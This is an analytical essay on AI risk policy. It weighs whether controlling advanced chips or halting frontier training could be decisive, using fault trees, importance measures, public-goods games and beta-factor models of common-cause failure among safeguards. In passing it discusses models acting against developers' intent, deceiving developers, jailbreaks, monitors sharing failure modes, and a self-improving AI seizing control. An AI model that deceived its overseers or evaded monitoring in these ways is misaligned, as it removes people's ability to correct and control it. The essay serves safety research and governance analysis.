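# When Control of a Single Chokepoint Could Decide AI Risk

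## The dispute over single solutions to AI risk

AI risk, as researchers use the term, is the chance that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause severe harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Developers and governments have many possible measures, including training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring their use, testing them before release, licensing and treaties. Some proposals rely far more on one measure than on the others. The best known would control the production of the advanced computer chips used to train AI, or halt the training of the most capable new models, with inspections to check compliance. Critics often dismiss such proposals as silver bullets, arguing that no single measure can solve a complex problem and that anyone who offers one therefore deserves distrust.

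But if one measure would remove most of the risk, the label is accurate and is not an objection to it. A critic also has to argue that no such measure exists for AI, that nobody could bring it into force, or that the same work would do more good elsewhere, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Brooks's argument and its arithmetic

The classic statement of the critique is *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on software by the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986). Hardware costs were falling fast in the 1980s, and managers wanted software costs to fall too. Brooks replied that he saw no single development, in technology or in management, that would by itself bring even a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

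He split the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulties lie in working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow machines and awkward programming languages. The great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties. By most accounts, high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had raised productivity at least fivefold, but that gain could be made only once.

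If a share *a* of all effort is accidental, a tool that removes the accidental part leaves 1 − *a* of the work and raises productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A fivefold gain needs *a* = 0.8 and a tenfold gain needs *a* = 0.9. Brooks thought the accidental share still remaining in 1986 was smaller than that. His conclusion therefore depends on his estimate of *a*, and the same calculation shows how large *a* must be for one fix to be enough.

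The same arithmetic applies to risk. A measure that closes off the paths carrying nine-tenths of a risk, and opens no new ones, cuts that risk tenfold. To use Brooks's argument against chip control, a critic has to show that much of the danger could arise without advanced chips. The complexity of AI does not establish this, since a complicated process can still depend on one scarce input.

Brooks was hopeful about steady work. "Skepticism is not pessimism", he wrote, and he expected a disciplined effort across many innovations to deliver the tenfold gain that no single one could. Brad Cox disputed even the claim that no single innovation would be enough, and prefaced his scanned copy of Brooks's essay with a note that he had founded a company on his disagreement with its main conclusion.

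### How layered defense became the default

Applied to AI, the critique is strongest when it starts from the variety of the risks and the unreliability of every known safeguard. A measure against terrorists who misuse a model may do nothing about a model that deceives its developers. Any single safeguard will fail under some conditions, and there is no second attempt after a catastrophe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a numerical example to show the advantage of having several. One safeguard with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failure, leave a chance of one in ten billion if they fail independently and disaster requires all ten to fail.

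This is defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Florian Mai, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, describe a shift toward it in AI safety. Researchers had often seen their task as finding *the* solution to the alignment problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Dung and Mai call this older view the "unitary model" and think defense in depth is better, because no known technique is nearly as reliable as catastrophic risks require.

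Google DeepMind's published strategy follows the newer view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They combine refusal training with monitoring, restricted access and protection against model theft to counter misuse. To address misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, they first try to train a model with the right aims, then add monitoring and access controls in case that training fails.

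Their reasons come partly from past disappointments. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them, is "not a silver bullet", they write. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers over about a decade on the related problem of inputs that fool image classifiers, and it remained largely unsolved. Shah and colleagues expect combined misuse detectors to have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but add that the research they cite on such combinations had not quantified the benefit. The central premise of the ten-safeguard calculation therefore remains a plausible expectation.

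OpenAI takes much the same position. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it writes that it is likely that "no single intervention is the 'solution'". The company models its approach on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, stacking defenses so that all of them would have to fail for an incident to occur. In an October 2025 livestream, it described safety as five layers, from the model's values outward to the safety of the whole system. But it called the innermost layer, value alignment, the most important long-term question for superintelligence, according to notes on the event in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*.

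The move away from single solutions is clearest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that this work was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he gave up that belief in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that current tools miss things, that researchers have no ground truth against which to measure their progress, and that proving a model contains no mechanism for deception looks harder still. He recommended using interpretability as one layer among several, because even a weak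 check is useful if its errors differ from those of the others.

Nanda's team accordingly moved from complete reverse-engineering toward narrower methods that it could test on current models, a change he described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). "We need a portfolio of different things," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast.

Nanda does not claim that the portfolio will be enough. He doubts that any present method can provide reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he sees three options, which are not to build it, to count on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or to deploy it without full reliability and gamble. Shah and colleagues also concede that their technical measures have limits. They write that governance is "equally if not more important", since an adversary can switch to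 whichever developer has weaker safeguards. One company's layers of safeguards do not bind other companies, but a company can install them by itself while it goes on building, which probably helps explain why they became the default among developers.

### Two lines of opposition

One objection is that some measures may be decisive if achieved, meaning that they would remove most of a stated risk once in force, however likely they are to be adopted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, makes this argument about chips. More capable AI comes from better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that governments could stop the growth in chips, because some steps of the supply chain depend on a single company and a rival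 would probably need more than a decade to replicate it. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, likewise wants governments to "target the chips" by replacing the kind that can train models with a kind that can only run approved ones. Krueger is a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a group that educates the public about AI risk.

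Both proposals rely somewhat less on a single solution than their critics suppose. MIRI's proposal also includes legal limits on research, because better algorithms would make smaller numbers of chips dangerous. MIRI calls its ideas first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

The other set of objections concerns the defensive layers themselves. Dung and Mai warn that different techniques may fail under the same conditions, in which case multiplying their failure probabilities would understate the risk. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) suspects that aligning a superintelligence looks so hard that most safety researchers may not really try, and may build "lots of smaller, less consequential defensive layers" instead. He presents this as a psychological risk, without data, and names no project that anyone should drop.

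A commenter on Delaney's post objected that safety engineers do not treat layers as a trade-off, and that even a barrier you think is great should have another behind it. Delaney answered that budgets are limited, so people must still choose between a few strong layers and many thin ones. The objection seems right about a reactor whose owner must pay for every required barrier. It is less convincing for a small research field, where anyone building one safeguard is unavailable to build another. Delaney also lists good reasons to spread effort, including diminishing returns to any one layer and the wider range of skills a broad program can use. One reply to Nanda's post complained, much as Delaney had, that the field had put too much into tractable work such as interpretability and testing while putting off the broader alignment problem.

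The two lines of opposition do not depend on each other. Dung and Mai favor defense in depth with more varied layers, and their argument does not require a halt. Chip control could be decisive even if the layers of a company's defenses failed independently.

### Training, inference and the making of a chip

Whether controlling chips could be a single solution to AI risk depends on how developers use them. Training creates or changes a model by running it on vast amounts of data, or scoring its attempts at tasks, and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or do a job, and it takes much less hardware than training. According to MIRI, as of August 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialized chips and months of work, with each chip drawing about as much power as an average American home. Training and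 inference overlap when a developer trains a model by trial and error, because the developer must run the model at length to produce the attempts.

The field calls this computing power "compute" and measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a government restricts training or requires monitoring. Better algorithms lower the computation needed for a given capability, so more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold over time.

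Making an AI chip takes several specialized steps. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuit, and a fabrication company, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, builds it on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer of the circuit, the fabrication company coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, uses a lithography machine to project a pattern onto the film, and etches or adds material along the pattern. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, which weigh around 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Other firms make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a plant joins the processor and memory into a single unit.

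A chokepoint is a step that many paths to an outcome need and few actors supply. EUV lithography is the clearest example in AI. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, calls the pause button "already built" in some ways because ASML's machines have remote kill switches. Switching off the machines would stop production of new advanced chips but leave existing chips running.

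### Decisive, achievable, or next in line

The term "silver bullet" tends to combine three separate claims about an intervention: that it would be decisive if achieved, that people could achieve it, and that it deserves the next researcher, grant or month of political attention.

Writers on chips have made different kinds of claims. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls compute governance particularly important "because it is feasible", which is a claim about achievability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the same year, supports that claim by arguing that compute is easier to detect, withhold from particular users and count than data or algorithms, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. These arguments don't establish how much risk would remain once governments had control. The Leverhulme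 Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* stresses that the report does not offer compute governance as a silver bullet for *all* issues in AI governance, and that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power. Both points are compatible with the view that chip control would be decisive for one stated risk, such as the secret training of a superintelligence.

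Even leaving aside a lever's costs, which a full comparison would include, its decisiveness does not settle where effort should go. In an invented example, a risk stands at 10%, and chip control would cut it to 2%. A team can spend a year either campaigning for the control, which raises its chance of adoption by half a percentage point, or building a monitor that is certain to remove a hundredth of the risk. The campaign lowers expected risk by 0.005 × 8, or 0.04 percentage points, while the monitor lowers it by 0.1 points. The campaign would be the better choice if it raised the chance of adoption by more than 1.25 points. At two points, for example, it would lower expected risk by 0.16 points.

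The control is equally decisive in both versions. The calculation includes only how much the team's work would change the control's chance of adoption, not its overall chance. A control with a 3% chance of adoption that nobody is working on can therefore be a better use of a year than one with a 60% chance that the team can't affect.

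## The theory of decisive control points

Whether one measure would remove most of a risk depends on how the paths to the harm are connected. Reliability engineers, who study how complex systems fail, draw those paths as fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) dates the first large-scale use of the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts split a catastrophic reactor accident into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities into one estimate.

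### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree starts from the outcome to avoid, which engineers call the top event, and works back to its causes through gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND, and gives the example D = A · (B + C), which expands to (A · B) + (A · C). Both combinations include A, so preventing A prevents D whatever happens to B and C.

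An invented tree for AI catastrophe can use the same structure with one more branch:

Catastrophe = A · (B + C) + D · E

- A: a developer trains a model far more capable than today's, which takes a large stock of advanced chips.
- B: that model acts against its developer's intent, and every safeguard fails.
- C: people misuse that model to cause mass harm.
- D: a model that already exists turns out to be capable enough to bring about a catastrophe.
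- E: someone uses it that way and nobody stops them.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Suppose A has a probability of 80% and, once A has happened, B has a probability of 6% and C of 4%. D has a probability of 20%, and if D is true, E has a probability of 10%. The path through A and B then contributes 0.8 × 0.06, or 4.8 percentage points of risk. The path through A and C contributes 3.2, and the path through existing models (D and E) contributes 2, for a total of 10%. This sum double-counts the cases in which two paths occur together. If the events are otherwise independent, the exact total is 9.7%.

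Engineers use "cut set" to mean a combination of failures that causes the top event. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines the minimal cut sets as the smallest such combinations, which here are A with B, A with C, and D with E. Preventing a catastrophe instead requires a set of steps that, when blocked, closes every path to it. Fault-tree manuals call this a path set, but network theory calls it a cut set because it cuts every route, and "cut set" has that meaning below.

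In the invented tree, blocking A and either D or E cuts every path. If A is not blocked, B and C must both be blocked, along with D or E. No single step is a cut set for the whole tree, but A alone is a cut set for the paths that carry 8 of the 10 points, so a lever on A would be decisive in that sense if achieved. A lever that blocked a step common to every path would remove the entire risk, but a lever can remove most of the risk without blocking every path.

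Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a much fuller tree for a single kind of catastrophe, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, becomes a superintelligence and seizes control. They put six conditions under AND gates:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds the first self-improving system.
- Containment fails.
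- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Each condition is a cut set on its own, so blocking any one would prevent the catastrophe, but most are not easy to block. Nobody can choose whether self-improvement is physically possible, for example. Barrett and Baum place an OR gate below "someone builds the first self-improving system", with many inputs, including a generally intelligent program, a specialist in AI research, a partial copy of the brain and a full brain emulation. A review board that stopped one kind of project would leave the others running. This condition becomes a practical control point only if all these routes share something that a few parties can withhold. Every route would use computing hardware, but Barrett and Baum do not list it among their six conditions. They also assign no probabilities.

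### Birnbaum's measure of importance

Engineers also rank the events in a tree. The best-known measure for doing so comes from the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum, and Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives three equivalent definitions of it. The first is the rate at which the probability of the top event changes as the probability of one event changes, with the other probabilities held fixed. The second is the difference between the probability of the top event when that one event is certain and when it is impossible. The third is the probability that the other events are in a state where this one decides whether the top event occurs.

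An event's own probability has no effect on its Birnbaum score. Multiplying the two gives what Rausand calls the improvement potential, which here is the risk that would disappear if someone blocked the event completely. For the invented tree, using simple addition:

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum's measure | Risk removed by blocking it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new frontier training | 80% | 0.10 | 8.0 |
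| B: new model acts against intent | 6% | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| C: people misuse new model | 4% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| D: existing model is capable enough | 20% | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| E: someone uses it for mass harm | 10% | 0.20 | 2.0 |

The last two columns rank the events differently. Lowering the probability of B by one percentage point cuts the total risk by 0.8 points, while the same reduction in A cuts it by only 0.1, so a supporter of alignment research could fairly cite Birnbaum's measure. A supporter of a halt could cite the last column, because a complete block on training would leave a fifth of the risk, while even perfect alignment would leave more than half. "Decisive if achieved" is a claim about the last column. Which work to fund next depends on how much it costs to lower each probability, which the tree doesn't show.

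Rausand cautions that the definition as a rate of change assumes the events are independent, so an analyst can't use it unmodified when several safeguards fail from a shared cause.

### Five conditions for a decisive lever

The tree also shows that control over a physical input, whether a chemical, a fissile metal or a chip, has to meet five conditions. The riskiest paths must need the input, and users must have no close substitute for it. The number of actors who control it must be small, and leakage must stay below the amount that can do harm. Control must also last as long as the danger does. If any one of these conditions isn't met, control can fail even when the other four are.

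Necessity depends on which branch carries the risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Chip control is therefore strong against A but weak against D and E. If the invented tree had 2 points of risk on new training and 8 on existing models, a perfect block on training would remove a fifth of the risk instead of four-fifths. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, would let people keep running existing systems under a halt because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous, and his case for controlling training depends heavily on that assumption.

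A substitute adds an OR gate underneath A. Suppose governments block the normal supply of chips, but developers still have a 50% chance of training the dangerous model by some other means. The training paths then contribute 5 percentage points of risk instead of 8, so total risk falls only from 10% to 7%, a 30% reduction. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, therefore counts an asset as a chokepoint only if it has few substitutes, is hard for new firms to supply and is hard to innovate around. He thinks ASML's EUV machines meet all three tests. But an older kind of lithography, which Nikon also sells, can still make 7-nanometer-class chips, which are somewhat behind the most advanced. Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could also let small clusters replace a large one.

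The number of actors matters because each one can refuse to take part. If each supplier of an input independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two suppliers and 35% with ten. A single supplier may also answer to more than one government, so a plan for control has to specify which governments can actually decide. Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former US and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over exports of ASML's machines. None of the former US officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying unilateral US controls. ASML depends on a light source made in San Diego and on chips designed with American software, so the Dutch government could hardly use ASML's monopoly against the United States.

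The harm from leakage depends on the number of chips that leak, even if they are a small share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and a control kept 99% of them in monitored facilities, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's range for a frontier training run. A control that looks almost perfect can therefore still leave event A possible. The owners of the leaked chips would have to gather them in one place or have distributed training good enough to make that unnecessary. Barnett likewise warns that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine a halt even if governments could easily track most of the world's supply.

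The passage of time most directly undermines the duration condition, because algorithmic progress shrinks the harmful amount. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If leaked chips start at a hundredth of the harmful amount, they reach it in about four years at the slow rate and in little more than one at the fast rate. Even a successful control only delays the danger unless people use the time to reduce it.

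Acting too late is a related problem. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the risk from that model moves from A to the branch for existing models, where chip control is weak. Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An intervention that would have removed 80% of the risk before such a model existed might remove far less the year after.

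The conditions also affect one another. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and marks where one would cause or aggravate another. For example, if governments fail to track existing chips, distributed training and algorithmic progress become more dangerous because more unmonitored hardware is available to exploit them. Multiplying five separate chances of success could give a badly wrong answer because one failure makes others more likely.

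### Weakest links and best shots

How the parties' efforts combine also matters. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases for goods that a community shares. In the weakest-link case, everyone gets the protection that the smallest contribution provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a published correction to the first paper, wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of party i and X is the amount that all of them receive. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max xᵢ. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with city walls. If one wall surrounds the city, whether attackers get in depends on its lowest point. If there are several walls, one inside another, it depends on the highest wall.

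A global halt on frontier training is a weakest-link problem. A catastrophic system built in any country would threaten all of them, as Barnett argues, so the country with enough chips that does least to prevent dangerous training sets the level of protection for everyone, however strict the others are. Safety research is closer to a best-shot problem, because one team that found a reliable way to align a superintelligence could give it to every developer. Getting every developer to use it would again be a weakest-link problem.

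Varian works out what self-interested parties do in each case. Each party benefits if the system works and bears the cost of its own effort. In the weakest-link case, no party benefits from making more effort than the others, so each matches the lowest effort it sees, up to the level it would choose for itself. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore decides the outcome. For a halt, that party would be a capable government that considers the danger small or the economic loss large. When costs differ between parties, reliability also falls as more join, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

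The same model has many equilibria, which are outcomes where no party gains by changing its choice alone. Any level of matched effort is stable, from zero up to the reluctant party's maximum. Two governments that both want a halt could therefore keep training because each expects the other to. Varian shows that the bad outcomes disappear when one party moves first and the other can see what it has done, since the second then matches it. Besides catching cheats, inspections let a government that prefers to halt see that its own halt would not be wasted. Varian also notes that a legal standard of care can direct everyone to the best equilibrium, and a published compute threshold might work in much the same way.

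Some evidence suggests that people do cooperate under these rules. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction that free riding is least common in weakest-link games, where every contribution is essential and nobody can leave the work to others, and most common in best-shot games. Their experiments strongly confirmed it.

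In Varian's simple model, no party gains when the shared system fails. But a state that kept training AI while its rivals halted might gain a military or commercial lead, at least until something went wrong, so it could have an incentive to be the weak link. Governments would need penalties large enough to cancel that advantage and a way to check one another's compliance.

Controlling chips reduces the number of parties whose restraint matters. An advanced chip needs lithography, memory and packaging, so a firm or government that withholds any one of these stops production. Refusal works like a best shot across the steps of the supply chain, but within one step it is a weakest-link problem, because if several companies make suitable memory, all of them must refuse. A control is therefore most promising at a step with a single supplier. A country that can't obtain chips can't start a large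 training run, whatever its government thinks about the risk. Such a control doesn't affect chips that buyers already own, which Barnett considers much harder to track than new production.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

The earlier comparison between campaigning for chip control and building a monitor follows a simple rule:

value of effort = total risk × share removed if achieved × added chance of achieving it

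The campaign's gain was 0.04 percentage points (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.005). Suppose the sure alternative cuts the total risk by only 0.3% of its size, instead of the monitor's 1%. Its gain is then 0.03 points (0.10 × 0.003). The campaign matches that gain if it adds 0.375 points to the chance of adoption, because 0.003 ÷ 0.80 is 0.00375.

Varying one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change from the first case | Campaign gains | Sure measure gains | Added chance at which they are equal |
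|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.375 |
| Total risk is 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.375 |
| Control removes only 40% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Campaign adds only 0.1 points | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.375 |
| Sure measure removes 1% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Control already has a 50% chance | 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.225 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

The size of the total risk cancels out, so people who disagree about whether the danger is 2% or 50% can still agree on which project is better, provided both projects act on the same risk. The last row shows that the control's overall chance of adoption matters indirectly. If governments have an even chance of adopting it anyway, the expected risk is already down to 6%, and a measure that removes 0.3% of the remaining risk is worth less. A measure aimed only at existing models would keep its full value.

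The weakest part of the comparison is the estimate of how much the campaign raises the chance of adoption. No team can observe whether its work moved the odds of a treaty from 3% to 3.5% or only to 3.1%, and that difference reverses the result. Supporters of the campaign can assume the higher figure and skeptics the lower, with little evidence to settle the matter. The builders of a "sure" measure can check that they have built it, but its benefit is often almost as uncertain.

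Under this rule, a budget too small to change the returns on any project achieves the most when all of it goes to the project with the highest value per unit of cost. Delaney gives diminishing returns and a wider range of skills as reasons for spreading effort. Both apply more strongly to a large field than to one team, so a sensible field could contain many kinds of project even if each team specialized in one.

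### Paths that nobody has drawn

The main objection to this approach is that the tree may be missing branches. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that the classical methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but fits AI systems poorly, because they have general abilities, work in open-ended settings and reach decisions by processes that people can't readily inspect. If the important paths are unknown, the argument goes, a prudent society should take many different measures and hope that some of them cover the paths no one foresaw.

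The strength of the objection depends on how much of the unknown risk the lever would also block. Suppose half of all the risk comes from paths nobody has foreseen, and the lever removes 80% of the other half. If it blocks none of the unforeseen paths, it removes 40% of the total risk. If it blocks half of them, it removes 65%, and if it blocks 80% of them, it removes 80%, as originally estimated.

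Not knowing the paths to disaster also weakens the alternative of blocking them one by one. A filter for questions about known pathogens or a test for one kind of deception is designed for a path someone has already imagined, and twenty such measures may all miss the same unforeseen path. Controlling a general input requires less foresight. Barrett and Baum put catch-all branches in their tree for designs nobody had thought of, and a self-improving AI of any of those designs would still have to run on hardware. If a new frontier model caused a disaster in a way no one had predicted, a halt on frontier training would have prevented it too.

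This reply covers surprises about what a new model that needs a lot of computation might do. It does not cover a discovery that lets people build dangerous systems with little computation, which Barnett considers speculative but potentially fatal to the whole scheme. It only partly covers new ways of getting more from existing models, such as running them for much longer on each problem. If that took a lot of computation, the work might still have to happen in large clusters that governments could monitor.

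Analysts can at least look for shared inputs without first listing every disaster. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that sorts hazards by features of the AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can access. Assessors ask how each feature could act as a bottleneck and trace backward from possible harms to the features that would enable them. This can't prove that no path is missing, but it tests whether an input is necessary more directly than a list of scenarios does.

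So the objection is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure and to keep some effort on existing models, but it doesn't show that a broad program would cover more of the unknown than controlling a common input would.

Relying on a single lever also creates a single point of failure. Barnett's plan bans training above a threshold and needs five supporting parts: moving large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, monitoring the hardware, tracking new chip production, limiting research, and verifying compliance internationally. If all five had to work and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the plan would have only a 59% chance of holding. When every part must work, the least reliable one is the best to strengthen first, according to Rausand's analysis.

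Other safeguards remain valuable alongside a strong control for the same reason. Suppose the control is in force but has a 5% chance of failing unnoticed, which would restore the 8 percentage points of risk on the training paths. Expected risk is 2% plus 0.4 points, or 2.4%. Now suppose developers had stopped maintaining their own safeguards because they trusted the control, so its failure would add 40 points. Expected risk would then be 4%. Algorithmic progress during the halt could make a late failure worse, since the same hidden chips would train a more capable model. Backup safeguards would limit the damage unless whatever defeated the control also defeated them.

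## The theory of safeguards that fail together

A backup safeguard helps only if it still works after the main safeguard has failed. That depends on what the two have in common, which nobody can work out from how often each fails on its own.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the defenses of hospitals and other hazardous workplaces to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defenses are machines, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others are people or written procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

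If the holes are independent, the chance that they line up is the product of the separate failure rates, so three layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in a thousand cases. The general rule for two layers, A and B, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that B fails when A has already failed. Suppose A and B each fail 10% of the time, but B fails in half of the cases where A does. They then fail together 5% of the time instead of 1%. A developer who tested each layer separately would measure 10% both times and see no sign of the problem.

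Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion for ten safeguards is also correct only if they fail independently. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, as often as one would alone.

Reason's account of how holes arise suggests why they might line up more often than by chance. Some come from "active failures", the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", which designers and managers create, often years earlier, through decisions about staffing, equipment or procedures. A hospital with too few staff might have tired nurses, a hurried pharmacist and skipped double checks all on the same night. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even as people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He also thought that managers could find and fix latent conditions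 before an accident, whereas the specific form of an active failure is often hard to foresee.

### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several items. For example, two pressure sensors will both fail if solids plug the pipe connection they share, or if a technician miscalibrates both in the same way. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as a common design, location, maintenance crew or piece of software.

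The most widely used model of such failures needs only one extra number, the beta factor, written here as *b*. It is the fraction of an item's failures that come from shared causes. Suppose each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*. The shared cause, which defeats every layer at once, has probability *bp*. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and all *n* of those separate failures coincide with probability ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*. The chance that every layer fails is therefore approximately

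P = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 1 percentage point however many layers there are. With two layers, the independent failures add 0.81 points, for a total of 1.81%. The total is 1.07% with three layers and almost exactly 1% with ten. The same calculation for other values of *b*, with every layer still failing 10% of the time, gives these chances of joint failure:

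| Share of failures with a common cause (*b*) | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, Dung and Mai's ten safeguards together are no better than a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate.

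Real equipment does have shared causes of failure. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating *b*, on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers give values between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices, such as valves, that carry out the response. Even at 0.5%, ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would fail together once in 2,000 cases, five million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

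Those values are for industrial hardware, and it would be a mistake to apply them to AI. Rausand notes that even in industry, common-cause failures are too rare for firm statistical estimates. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* adds that operating records may not include the rare events with the worst consequences. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to redundant software in digital control systems, where the analyst has to identify the features that would make several copies fail together.

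Software may well be the closer comparison. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, point out that failures from a common hardware fault are often spread over time, which has helped reactor operators cope. But identical programs in identical systems can fail at the same moment. Similarly, if a developer uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, an input that misleads one may also mislead the other.

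### Removing a shared cause or adding a layer

The beta-factor model also shows when to stop adding layers. Starting from two layers with *b* = 10%, adding a third cuts joint failure from 1.81% to 1.07%, while halving *b* cuts it only to 1.40%. Once there are three layers, halving *b* helps more. It cuts joint failure to 0.59%, while adding seven more layers cuts it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. From the third layer on, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the term *bp*, which adding similar layers cannot reduce.

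Rausand points out that the model holds each item's total failure rate constant, so lowering *b* relabels shared failures as independent ones instead of removing them. But unblocking the common pipe doesn't make the sensors more likely to fail separately. If half the shared failures disappear and the independent ones stay at 9%, three layers fail together 0.57% of the time, slightly less often than the table shows.

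An example in the Commission's procedures shows how little redundancy can help when the redundant lines share a part. An emergency water system has two parallel pump lines, each with a valve, but both draw through one intake pipe that has a third valve of the same type. If the intake valve fails, the system fails even if the other two valves work. The analyst can therefore ignore the chance that the other two fail together, and a third pump line would hardly improve the system for the same reason.

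Engineers reduce shared causes of failure mainly by making redundant parts different and by testing them. Zio (2025) distinguishes equipment diversity (buying from different manufacturers) from functional diversity (relying on different physical principles). The timing of maintenance and testing also matters. In another of the Commission's examples, a crew services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If the crew makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before anyone repeats it on the third.

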